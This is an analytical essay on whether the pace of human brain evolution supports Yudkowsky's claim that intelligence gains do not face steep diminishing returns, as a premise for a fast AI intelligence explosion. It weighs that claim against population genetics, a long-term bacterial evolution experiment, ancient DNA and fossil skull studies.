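# What the pace of human evolution says about the difficulty of greater intelligence

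## What did Yudkowsky infer from human evolution?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, and each gain in ability helps to produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design an even better machine. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the newer name "recursive self-improvement" for the chain in which one AI system creates the next, including cases where people still do most of the work. The speed of such a chain would depend largely on how much harder each gain in intelligence is to reach than the last. Human evolution is relevant to the debate because it is one of the few known cases in which a process turned a less intelligent kind of creature into a more intelligent one.

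In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky took the pace of human evolution as evidence that gains in intelligence do not become much harder to achieve. The report is about "cognitive reinvestment", which means using mental work to produce better minds, which then do more or better mental work. He compared this to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. When k is below one, the reaction dies out. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes; in a bomb, k might be about 2.3. The corresponding views of AI are that self-improvement fizzles, grows at about the pace of an economy, or explodes.

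Yudkowsky attributes roughly the middle view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University whom he had debated earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the book of that debate. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "foom" is slang for a very fast one.) Much of the debate was about whether the growth would come from one project or the whole economy. Yudkowsky's first evidence for the explosive view is the history of human ancestors.

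### Selection in, ability out

Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an input and mental ability as the output. Selection here means that in each generation some individuals leave more surviving offspring than others, partly because of their brains. If later gains in ability took more selection than earlier gains of the same size, returns were diminishing.

Much depends on what counts as input. One can divide the gain in ability by elapsed time, by cumulative selection pressure (the pressure added up over all generations), or by the number of mutations that spread. Let A stand for ability, t for time, S for cumulative selection on intelligence, and p for the pressure at a given moment. Then

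dA/dt = (dA/dS) × p

Progress in a given period equals the gain per unit of selection multiplied by the amount of selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rose by ten points in each of two successive periods of a million years. The gain per year was the same in both. If selection pressure was five times as strong in the second period, however, each unit of selection produced only a fifth as much gain. But if the supply of useful mutations set the pace, and a hundred of them spread in each period, the gain per mutation did not change.

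Dated fossils are direct evidence only of gains per unit of time. Gains per unit of selection and per mutation are closer to what matters for AI, because they describe how hard it is to improve a brain of a given quality. Yudkowsky connects the two by calling evolutionary time a "proxy measure" of cumulative selection, but the proxy is exact only if selection pressure was constant.

### The argument from dates

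Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. (*Australopithecus* was an early upright-walking genus more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees.) The second step was therefore shorter than the first. If it had taken ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 32 million years.

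Yudkowsky's comparison still holds with more recent dates. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (Van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists first appearances of 4.2 million years ago for the oldest *Australopithecus* species in its table, 1.81 million for *H. erectus* and 200,000 for *H. sapiens*. The intervals between them are about 2.4 and 1.6 million years. The paper's statistical corrections for gaps in the fossil record change these to 2.2 to 2.3 million and 1.8 to 2.0 million. This raises the ratio of the second interval to the first, which slightly weakens Yudkowsky's case, but the ratio is still far below ten.

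But similar intervals prove little unless the steps were of similar size. Yudkowsky himself objects that anyone can pick three named fossils, and that *H. erectus* may have its own name because it lived long ago rather than because it marks a halfway point in ability. His reply is impressionistic. Changes in throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes look to him linear over time or moderately faster, but not slower. None of these measures intelligence directly, so the observation is much stronger evidence against a steep slowdown than against a mild one.

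Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains process information, so he needs an extra step to draw conclusions from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and further thinking no longer helped its owner to survive and reproduce, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable than before, and returns cannot have collapsed. He concedes that brain growth provides very little numerical evidence of how large those returns were.

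### Folding the curve in

Natural selection improves minds from outside. In a thought experiment Yudkowsky calls "folding in", a mind instead uses its own ability to improve itself, and each improvement remains as difficult as it was for evolution.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) illustrates the arithmetic with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received grows linearly, as y = m × t. If the investor instead buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows exponentially, following dy/dt = m × y. In the same way, progress that had been linear under outside pressure would accelerate once the output fed back into the input.

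Yudkowsky predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough" from this. A mind too weak to find improvements comparable to those made by long natural selection stalls low on the curve until someone else improves it. A mind strong enough to start climbing the curve climbs faster and faster. Some minds between these two cases would make slow, steady progress, but he expects that range to be narrow. His 2008 post called it a "keyhole", which a system could pass through only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law.

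The equation supports less than this. One reader replied under the post that m can take any value, so the formula doesn't distinguish slow from fast. An exponential that doubles every century has the same shape as one that doubles every day. Yudkowsky's stalled AI may also still be improving, because he counts a system as flatlined if it would need fifty years to carry out the changes it has already planned. His forecast amounts to saying that self-improvement is unlikely to run at a speed that people find moderate, and supporting that requires some idea of m as well as the shape of the curve.

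Diminishing returns can also produce a middle course without fine tuning of speed. If ability grew as the square root of cumulative effort, a mind supplying its own effort would improve at a constant rate forever (with A = √S and dS/dt = A, the solution starting from zero is A = t/2). The evolutionary evidence has to exclude curves of this kind, and comparing intervals is a reasonable way to look for them. Under steady selection, the second of two equal steps on a square-root curve starting from zero takes three times as long as the first. But hominins came after hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution, and a stretch of five million years that late on the curve would look almost straight. It would also bring almost no gain, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans if selection pressure was steady.

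### From steady pressure to rising pressure

At the start of section 3 of his report, Yudkowsky makes steady selection pressure a premise of his argument. He reasons that if "a steady pressure from natural selection" achieved significant returns from improving hominin intelligence, then researchers who become better at improving themselves ought to accelerate. He adds that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian history, with no innovation as fundamental as the invention of sex. *Hard Takeoff* is blunter and calls the pressure constant.

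In section 3.6, Yudkowsky drops the assumption of constant selection pressure. A species can undergo only so much selection in total, but selection can shift from one trait to another, and he thinks this almost certainly happened among hominins. The more they did with their brains, the more their competition depended on brains, whereas scorpions, he notes, are more likely to compete on armour. When he announced the report online, he likewise described selection pressures as "probably increasing" over hominin history. He therefore doesn't simply claim that the pressure was constant, even though his short summary reads that way.

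Yudkowsky accepts that if selection pressure rose over time, returns on selection look worse than returns on time. Brain growth moderately faster than linear over time would then fit strictly linear returns on selection. He still thinks it possible that returns increased, with more sophisticated brains being easier to improve, but he no longer thinks the evolutionary record can establish this. He still denies that returns fell off significantly.

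The dates alone cannot support that denial. If selection on brains was ten times as strong after *H. erectus* appeared, the last 1.8 million years contained as much selection as 18 million years at the earlier strength, more than five times the amount in the preceding 3.2 million years. Yudkowsky even considers a thousandfold rise. His main defence at this point is the principle from population genetics that a mutation with too small an advantage will probably disappear before it spreads.

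### One intelligent species

He also argues that if returns did diminish strongly, no species should be far ahead of all the others. If full grammar took much more selection to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler kind of speech without complex syntax, then chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominins were acquiring grammar. He uses poison as a comparison, since millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by having far better poison than its nearest competitor.

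This test works only if the followers are under similar selection to the leader. On the square-root curve, a leader with 100 units of cumulative selection is 41% ahead of a follower with 50, and after both receive 300 more, the lead shrinks to 7%. But if the leader always receives ten times as much selection as the follower, it stays more than three times as able, and the absolute gap keeps widening even though returns diminish for both. Yudkowsky himself thinks that selection came to focus on hominin brains, so we would expect chimpanzees to lag behind on either kind of curve. Elsewhere in the report, he also attributes their lag to the fact that hominin genes could not pass into the chimpanzee population, an explanation that holds whatever the returns.

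*Homo sapiens* also became the only surviving kind of human fairly recently. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* gives dates of 108,000 to 117,000 years ago for late *H. erectus* on Java, 60,000 to 100,000 for the small-bodied *H. floresiensis* at Liang Bua cave on Flores, and about 67,000 for *H. luzonensis* in the Philippines. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* reports DNA of Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals, in layers some 80,000 to 50,000 years old. The published dates that van Holstein and Foley use put the last Neanderthals at about 40,000 years ago. So at least five kinds of human were alive around 67,000 years ago, and Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. *H. sapiens* therefore had the near-competitors that he says diminishing returns predict. But they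 are weak evidence for diminishing returns, because they inherited much of their ability from ancestors they shared with *H. sapiens* rather than catching up from far behind.

A species also doesn't need a long lead to become the sole survivor. When two species depend on the same food and territory, a small advantage can be enough to eliminate the weaker one. The survivor's nearest living relative is then a more distant one, as the chimpanzee is for humans. Poisonous species mostly don't compete with each other like this, so they are a poor comparison. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, as part of a dispute over whether human-like intelligence is improbable. A trait may look unique because the other lineages that had it died out, or because the first lineage to acquire it prevented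 others from doing so.

It is less clear whether *H. sapiens* did eliminate its relatives. Van Holstein and Foley found that extinction rates in the genus *Homo* fell as the number of species rose, whereas competition would normally make them rise. The probability of this pattern was above 99% in the two models that allowed for gaps in the fossil record and 77% in the model that did not. However, their table contains only seven species of *Homo*, and a pattern across two million years cannot settle what happened in the last fifty thousand. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* also leaves open the question of why only one human species remains. Whatever the answer, Yudkowsky's test is weakened because it assumes that sole survival indicates a large lead, which nobody has shown.

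All this evidence comes from the one lineage that produced the people studying it. Even if intelligence were almost impossible to evolve, anyone studying the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Yudkowsky answers with a result he takes from Hanson and from the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who open all five will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be far apart in the history of any planet where they all occurred. The five most popular candidates that Mills and colleagues collected, from the origin of life to *H. sapiens*, are on average 840 million years apart. The change from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens* took only five million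 years, which is too short for it to be a plausible step of this kind.

The reply addresses freak luck but not a milder bias. People study the lineage in which intelligence went furthest, and selection for intelligence may have met diminishing returns much earlier in other lineages. One case shows that blind selection can get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans in about five million years, but not how many lineages would have done as well under the same selection.

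## Can rising selection pressure hide diminishing returns?

Suppose hominin ability rose by one unit in one period and by two units in the next, equally long period. If selection on brains stayed constant, the gain per unit of selection doubled. If selection doubled too, the gain per unit of selection stayed the same. If selection rose tenfold, the gain per unit of selection fell to a fifth, even though a graph of ability against time would curve upwards. Rising selection pressure can therefore hide diminishing returns in principle, and the dispute is over how large a decline it could have hidden.

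### Why selection on brains probably grew stronger

The Price equation, which Yudkowsky cites in a footnote, gives an exact meaning to selection on a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and w is the individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference in the trait between parents and their offspring. In words, a trait's average changes because individuals with more of it have more (or fewer) offspring, and because offspring may differ from their parents.

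The first term, selection, equals β × Var(z), where Var(z) measures how much individuals vary in the trait and β is the proportional increase in offspring that goes with one more unit of it. Selection on brains becomes stronger if brains vary more, or if the same difference in ability matters more for reproduction. If one unit of ability once meant 1% more offspring and later meant 5% more, selection became five times as strong. The shift Yudkowsky describes towards competition by thinking would raise β in this way.

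### The limit from population genetics

Yudkowsky's reply is about what happens to single mutations. Even a useful mutation usually disappears, because its first few bearers may die young or fail to pass it on. If it raises its bearers' expected offspring by a proportion s, its probability of fixation, or spreading to the whole population, is about 2s. Fixation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In his example, N = 500,000 and s = 0.03, so about 94% of such mutations disappear and the rest take about 875 generations (2 × 13.12 / 0.03) to reach fixation.

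Geneticists often use an effective population size of around 10,000 for human ancestors. At that size, a mutation with s = 0.03 takes about 614 generations to reach fixation. A mutation with s = 0.001 takes about 18,400 generations, or 460,000 years at 25 years per generation, and only one such mutation in 500 reaches fixation.

Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on each mutation cannot have fallen far. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, most would have vanished and the rest would have spread very slowly, and "we wouldn't get much evolution, period". He thinks three claims cannot all be true: that humans are only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, that cumulative selection on hominin brains was large, and that the advantage from each new mutation shrank greatly. By his argument, anyone who expects geneticists to discover enormous selection on brains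 should also expect the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees to be enormous.

Drift swamps selection only when s is near 1/(2N), which is 0.00005 for a population of 10,000, or 1/600 of Yudkowsky's 3%. Time sets a stricter limit. About 72,000 generations have passed in the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*, and by the formula a mutation needs an s of at least about 0.00026 to spread in that time, which is still less than a hundredth of 3%.

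But progress would slow long before that point. If useful mutations keep arising at the same rate and s falls tenfold, a tenth as many reach fixation and each adds a tenth as much to fitness, so fitness rises a hundred times more slowly. This helps Yudkowsky's case more than the drift threshold does, because even a moderate fall in s would slow progress considerably.

### Offspring are not ability

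The formulas limit s, which measures reproductive success, but Yudkowsky needs a limit on gains in ability. Roughly, s = β × a, where a is how much a mutation improves ability and β is again the reproductive value of ability. When β rises, a can fall while s stays the same.

Yudkowsky concedes that rising selection pressure can hide diminishing returns under runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. A tiny cognitive advantage then brings a large reproductive one, and he accepts that such inflated advantages are weak evidence about a machine working on protein folding. Otherwise, he thinks finding diminishing returns requires a "baroque" reading of the evidence. But his own explanation for rising pressure also implies that β rose. Sexual selection can raise β, and competition for food or allies would raise it too.

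In the toy case, if useful mutations arise at a constant rate, the number that fix is proportional to βa and each adds a to ability, so ability grows in proportion to βa². If β rises tenfold while progress only doubles, a² falls to a fifth of its earlier value and a to about 45%. Yet s, which equals βa, becomes about 4.5 times as large, so these less useful mutations spread faster and more reliably than the earlier ones. With the thousandfold rise that Yudkowsky considers, and steady progress, a could fall to about 3% of its starting value while s grew from 0.1% to about 3%. The fixation formulas allow this. Estimates of selection from fossil skulls have some bearing on whether β could have risen so much.

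Useful mutations may also have become rarer without becoming smaller. A mutation that fixed must have had a reasonable advantage, but we can't tell from its success how many useless or harmful mutations arose for each one like it. If improvements became ten times rarer and β rose tenfold, progress would continue at the same speed and each successful mutation would help as much as before, even though the search had become ten times harder. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) studied viruses that infect bacteria, keeping some populations so small that drift overwhelmed selection and fitness declined. As fitness fell, the most significant change in the effects of mutations was a drastic increase in the rate of beneficial ones. By the same pattern, well-adapted populations would have fewer improvements available.

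Finally, the formulas describe a new mutation that starts in a single individual. Selection can also act on thousands of variants at once, including ones that are already common. A variant carried by a fifth of the population is unlikely to vanish by chance. If many such variants each affect the brain slightly, small shifts in their frequencies can change the average brain a lot before any of them fixes. Over millions of years, the supply of variation still depends on new mutations, so Yudkowsky's limit still partly applies on that timescale.

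### Serial depth

Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. If selection on hominin brains became hundreds or thousands of times stronger, one might expect humans to have some new and complex organ of thought. Yudkowsky explains its absence by "serial depth", the number of changes that have to happen one after another.

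Suppose mutation B helps only individuals who also carry mutation A. While A is rare, sexual reproduction keeps separating the two, and B gives almost no advantage. A has to become common before selection favours B, and both have to be common before selection favours a mutation C that depends on them. Independent improvements can spread at the same time, but a complex mechanism with many interdependent parts cannot arise this way. In a population of 10,000, steps with s = 0.03 take about 614 generations each, so roughly 117 of them could happen one after another in the time since *H. erectus*. With s = 0.001, about four could. These figures are rough, since B can begin to spread before A is universal, and each new mutation also takes time to arise.

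Strong selection might enlarge a brain without redesigning it because a redesign requires many steps in sequence. But stronger selection still speeds up a redesign, since by the same formula a tenfold increase in s makes each step ten times faster. The resemblance between human and chimpanzee brains is therefore some evidence against very strong selection on the individual steps of any long sequence.

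### Bacteria under nearly constant selection

Diminishing returns are easier to see when selection pressure hardly changes. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.7 generations until they run out of glucose. Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) that the bacteria exchange no genes, so all variation comes from new mutations. Researchers also freeze samples so they can revive old bacteria and compete them against newer ones. They measure fitness as the ratio of the competitors' growth rates. *LTEE Updates* (2025) records that the team froze the samples for generation 82,500 in November 2025.

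Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the curve that best fits the first 50,000 generations:

w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. On this curve fitness rises by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations, but by only about 2% between generations 40,000 and 50,000. It never reaches a ceiling. To test it, the team ran more than 1,100 new competitions, and found a gain of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The curve had predicted 3.9%, and a rival curve with a ceiling only 1.3%.

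Some of the slowdown comes from shrinking benefits per mutation. Lenski reports that the successful mutations of roughly the first 2,000 generations had large effects, and that beneficial mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. The fitness curve alone cannot establish the second point. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve also fits models in which mutations do not alter each other's effects, because the population can use up the best mutations first.

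*Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* offers more direct evidence by comparing fitness with the number of mutations in samples from the populations. In the first 4,000 generations, each additional small change to the DNA was associated with a fitness gain of 0.011. Across later samples, the gain was 0.0088. Each additional mutation caused by a mobile piece of DNA was associated with a gain of 0.014 in the early period and a loss of 0.0043 across later samples. These are correlations, so they do not measure the effect of any particular mutation.

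Useful mutations also became rarer. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genome and measured the effects on fitness. In one population, 6.8% of the disruptions were beneficial in the ancestor, 4.3% at generation 2,000 and 3.2% at generation 15,000. Only 5.9% of the disruptions that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000. Others had become beneficial by then, which helps to explain why fitness kept rising.

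The experiment weakens the idea that evolution must soon stall when returns fall. Adaptation continued even though the proportional gain per 10,000 generations dropped about twentyfold. But billions of mutations have occurred in each population, so even rare and slight improvements appear. A population of 10,000 hominins would have had far fewer mutations.

One population is also a laboratory example of serial depth. The flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use in the presence of oxygen. Around generation 31,000 this population began to grow on citrate, and by generation 66,000 none of the others had done so. According to Lenski, the ability required an unusual rearrangement of DNA, and efficient growth on citrate also depended on certain other mutations.

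The bacteria are a poor model of hominins in other ways. They began in an unfamiliar environment where quick gains were available, often from breaking genes they did not need, whereas hominin brains had already been under selection for a very long time. The bacteria also reproduce without sex, so beneficial mutations in different lineages compete instead of combining. Fitness in a flask also differs from a specific ability like intelligence. Even selection in the experiment is only nearly constant, since *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found that the benefits of five common early mutations depend on how many of the surrounding bacteria carry them. Still, *Epistasis and evolution* describes a similar slowdown in yeast and viruses. Steep diminishing returns are therefore common under selection in a stable environment, and showing that brains were an exception would take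 specific evidence.

### Recent selection in humans

When Yudkowsky wrote, the most dramatic evidence that human evolution had sped up was a 2007 paper by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, who used the DNA of living people to argue that genetic change had accelerated about a hundredfold since farming began. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this change involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to different latitudes. He also argued that even with a hundredfold acceleration, returns per mutation could not have fallen much.

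Researchers can now follow such changes in ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether people's relatedness and when they lived together predicted the variant's frequency better than relatedness alone. They found strong evidence of directional selection at 479 places in the genome, compared with 21 in a 2024 study. The median s was 0.86%. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation with that s would take more than 50,000 years to spread to everyone.

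Most of the favoured variants do not fit the formulas for new mutations. About a third are the original form of the gene, and another third are roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them that strongly. Selection can also reverse. A variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues found stronger selection on immune and metabolic traits in the Bronze Age than before farming, so pressure on particular traits can clearly rise within a few thousand years. They did not confirm a hundredfold acceleration, and they attribute only about 2% of all changes in variant frequencies to directional selection.

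The researchers also examined polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, weighting each by its association with a trait today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. The signals persisted until the researchers removed hundreds of variants, so selection seems to have acted on many existing variants with small effects. The schooling result also held up when they used effects measured in East Asians, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of West Eurasian migration.

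It is much less clear that ancient people became more intelligent. The scores are based on data from people in industrial societies, and selection could not have favoured schooling or test performance before either existed. Many of the variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons other than intelligence. Akbari and colleagues found no signal of selection on brain volume.

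*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* likewise found that a score for general cognition rose over time among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, while a score linked to language stayed flat. It correlated the scores with the age of the remains, and migration can bias the results of this method. In the larger study, an apparently overwhelming trend in the height score disappeared once the researchers accounted for ancestry. Both studies also cover only one region and at most the last 19,000 years, about 1% of the time since *H. erectus* appeared.

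## What do fossils show about the growth of the human brain?

Fossil skulls cover the long stretch of hominin history for which there is no ancient DNA. Researchers estimate brain size from endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. Yudkowsky's impression was that hominin brains grew linearly over time or moderately faster, which can be checked against several studies published since he wrote.

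### Growth and standstill

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) merged fourteen earlier datasets into one series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years. He followed the broad lineage that led to living people and left out side branches. He grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins, which is roughly the precision of their dates.

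His test relies on how the measured rate of change varies with the length of the interval. If brains grow steadily, the average rate is the same over a thousand generations as over a hundred thousand. If brain size changes at random, many steps cancel out, so the net change grows only with the square root of time and the rate falls as the interval gets longer. In stasis, net change hardly builds up, so the rate falls even faster.

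By this test, brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed about the same size again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Nearly all the growth happened in about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. The dates of these changes are uncertain by several hundred thousand years, and Gingerich found that climate, other animals and hominin behaviour offered no simple explanation for them.

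The result also depends on the size of the time bins. With bins of 50,000 years, the two growth phases look like random change. With bins of 200,000 years, they look directional again, but the standstills look random. A single trend line through all the data makes the whole history look directional. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that weak but persistent selection would produce this pattern, because random changes hide it over short intervals and cancel out over long ones. So the sensitivity to bin size isn't evidence against steady selection. A standstill of 800,000 years is harder to reconcile with steady selection, unless the brain's wiring improved during that time instead of its size. With only two growth phases on record, it is hard to tell whether later gains were harder to evolve than earlier ones.

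### One curve on two scales

The line that Gingerich fitted to the whole series rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, which means that brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years (ln 2 / 0.416). The line rises from about 375 cubic centimetres 3.19 million years ago (1,412 / e^(0.416 × 3.19)) to 1,412 today.

This growth is constant at about 52% per million years, so the brain adds more volume over time, about 350 cubic centimetres in the first half of the period and about 680 in the second. Whether the growth is "linear" or "faster" therefore depends on whether the scale is logarithmic or absolute. Gingerich uses logarithms because he thinks proportional differences between brains matter more than absolute ones.

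Neither scale measures intelligence, and we can't tell from skulls alone how ability depends on brain volume. If each doubling of volume adds the same amount of ability, the fitted line implies that ability grew steadily. If ability is proportional to volume, its growth accelerated. If each doubling adds less than the last, its growth slowed.

### Faster growth in later species

Larger primates generally have larger brains, so two studies allowed for body size. Both found that brain growth accelerated. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, compared the average brain size of each of nine kinds of hominin with the size expected of a primate of the same weight. The brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* was 59% larger than expected, that of *H. erectus* 121% larger and that of *H. sapiens* 238%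 larger.

They then fitted four models to the way this excess changed after the split from chimpanzees. Accelerating growth towards larger brains fitted best, with a score of −23.38 (lower is better). Acceleration without a consistent direction scored −21.93, and steady directional growth scored −17.56. By the usual conversion, the evidence for the best model is only about twice as strong as for the second, but about eighteen times as strong as for steady growth. The models were fitted to only nine averages, so this ranking is tentative.

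Average brain size can rise because brains grow within each species, or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. We would expect the first if selection among individuals drove the growth, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues studied 285 individual skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They found growth within species, and no separate trend between species after allowing for body mass. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an earlier estimate, by Du and colleagues, that 64% to 88% of the trend arose within lineages.

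Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues worked with logarithms of brain size, so this means the percentage rate of growth rose, whereas Gingerich's straight line implies a constant rate. Their method fits one slope to each species, so it can hide a period without growth in a long-lived species. Their weakest data are on body mass, because 184 of the skulls had no estimate of their own. For those skulls, they drew values at random from the range for the species, and they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different draws, dates and family trees.

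Püschel and colleagues conclude that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species and periods than in others. This agrees with Yudkowsky's later view that the pressure rose, so the faster growth may simply have required more selection.

### Random change or selection?

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, found little sign of directional selection. They recorded landmarks on 63 fossil and 24 recent *Homo* skulls and arranged them in two lines of descent, one ending in *H. sapiens* and the other in Neanderthals. They compared six models: gradual directional selection, random change, stasis, strict stasis, movement towards an optimum, and sudden change between long standstills.

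In the *H. sapiens* line, the main change in braincase shape was towards a higher and broader skull. Random change had 96% of the statistical support as the explanation for this trend, and directional selection had less than 4%. For braincase size, stasis had 84% of the support and directional selection had 0.1%. In the Neanderthal line, random change was the best-supported explanation for the main trend in shape, and strict stasis was the best supported for size.

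Stasis is a strange description of a braincase that more than doubled in volume. Part of the explanation is that one line has only six time steps and the other only five, and that braincase size fell again in later *H. sapiens*. The method also penalises models with more parameters. Random change is the directional model with an average step of zero, so the directional model always fits at least as well before the penalty. It did fit better on the measurements that best tracked brain expansion, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameter.

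Each model also assumes that one process operated throughout, so the alternation that Gingerich found could only appear as sudden change between standstills, which takes more data to detect. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they may lack the data to test such models, and that selection could have acted in parts of the lineage. When they removed the two skulls of early *Homo*, the models that best fit the Neanderthal line became movement towards an optimum and sudden change. Their landmarks are also on the outside of the skull, where features such as the brow affect the measurements. Their results are reasonable evidence against steady directional selection over two million years, but much weaker evidence against selection in bursts.

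"Random" here means only that the steps have no consistent direction. Selection can cause such steps if it keeps changing course. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, instead asked whether genetic drift could have moved brain size as far as it went. Under drift alone, the variance of the change in log brain size is

e × t / N

where e is the heritable variation in brain size relative to the square of its average, t is the number of generations and N is the effective population size. With e = 0.009, t = 74,000 and N = 5,000, the variance is 0.13. Drift would then typically change brain size by a factor of about 1.4, up or down. The growth in the fossil record was 3.4 standard deviations from the drift expectation, or 2.1 in a version that also allows for new mutations.

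Roseman and Auerbach conclude that natural selection was involved, and that hominin brains probably followed a best size that kept shifting. This is compatible with Hubbe and Harvati's results, since brains following a shifting best size could look like a random walk. It fits less well with the idea that evolution was steadily optimising intelligence. If the best size changed with diet, climate or social life, the pace of brain growth partly reflects how fast those conditions changed, and is weaker evidence of how hard it was for better brains to evolve.

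### How strong was the selection?

Roseman and Auerbach also estimated the strength of selection the growth required, by dividing the change per generation by e. Over long intervals they got 0.01, which means that a brain 10% larger than average went with about 0.1% more offspring. Estimates for body mass and other physical traits in wild populations average about 0.3. Applying the same formula directly to Gingerich's fitted line gives about 0.001 (0.416 / 40,000 generations / 0.009).

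Over single generations the estimate is 1.67, more than a hundred times higher. But it comes from a rate that counts changes in both directions, including many that cancelled out. Selection that strong did not continue for hundreds of thousands of years.

Selection on intelligence could have been strong even if the low figure is correct, because the figure measures only the net effect on brain size. A larger brain may have helped its owner think but also used more energy and made birth more dangerous, and strong opposing pressures can nearly cancel out. The figure would not include selection for better wiring at all.

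These estimates also cannot show whether selection on ability rose a thousandfold, a possibility Yudkowsky considered. The formula treats e as constant, so a given amount of selection always produces the same percentage growth, and any change in the growth rate counts as a change in the strength of selection. Because the method assumes constant returns, at least for size, it cannot test for diminishing returns.

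Large brains might even evolve without any direct selection for them. In one computer model, growing females divide energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Fertility depends only on the amount of reproductive tissue, and survival is constant. But adult brains still evolve from less than 0.5 kg to about 1.3 kg, because difficult foraging, and apparently culture, create a genetic link between a large brain and more reproductive tissue later in life. Without that link, brain size in the model does not evolve.

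Calling the brain a "by-product" may make it sound more useless than it is in this model. Brains support the skills that females use to obtain energy, and larger-brained females can end up with more offspring. In the Price equation's terms, brain size and offspring can still vary together, which is all Yudkowsky needs for selection on a trait. The model is more of a problem for his use of dates. It reproduces the brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* when only the mix of challenges and how benefits increase with skill are changed. On this account, differences in brain size reflect different ways of life, and we can learn little from the fossil curve about how difficult it was to improve a brain. But the result depends on the model's assumptions about energy and growth, and shows only that such a history is possible.

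### Brain size and intelligence

Yudkowsky argues that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting, for instance, can increase total spending on lighting because people use more of it. In an animal near equilibrium, a little more energy should give the same reproductive benefit whether it goes to the brain or the immune system. A more efficient brain can upset this balance, and energy then shifts to the brain until the two benefits are equal again.

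Larger brains would in turn have made better algorithms more valuable, just as a 1% improvement is worth more to a large company than to a small one. He thinks this feedback loop is possible but sees no good way to estimate its strength.

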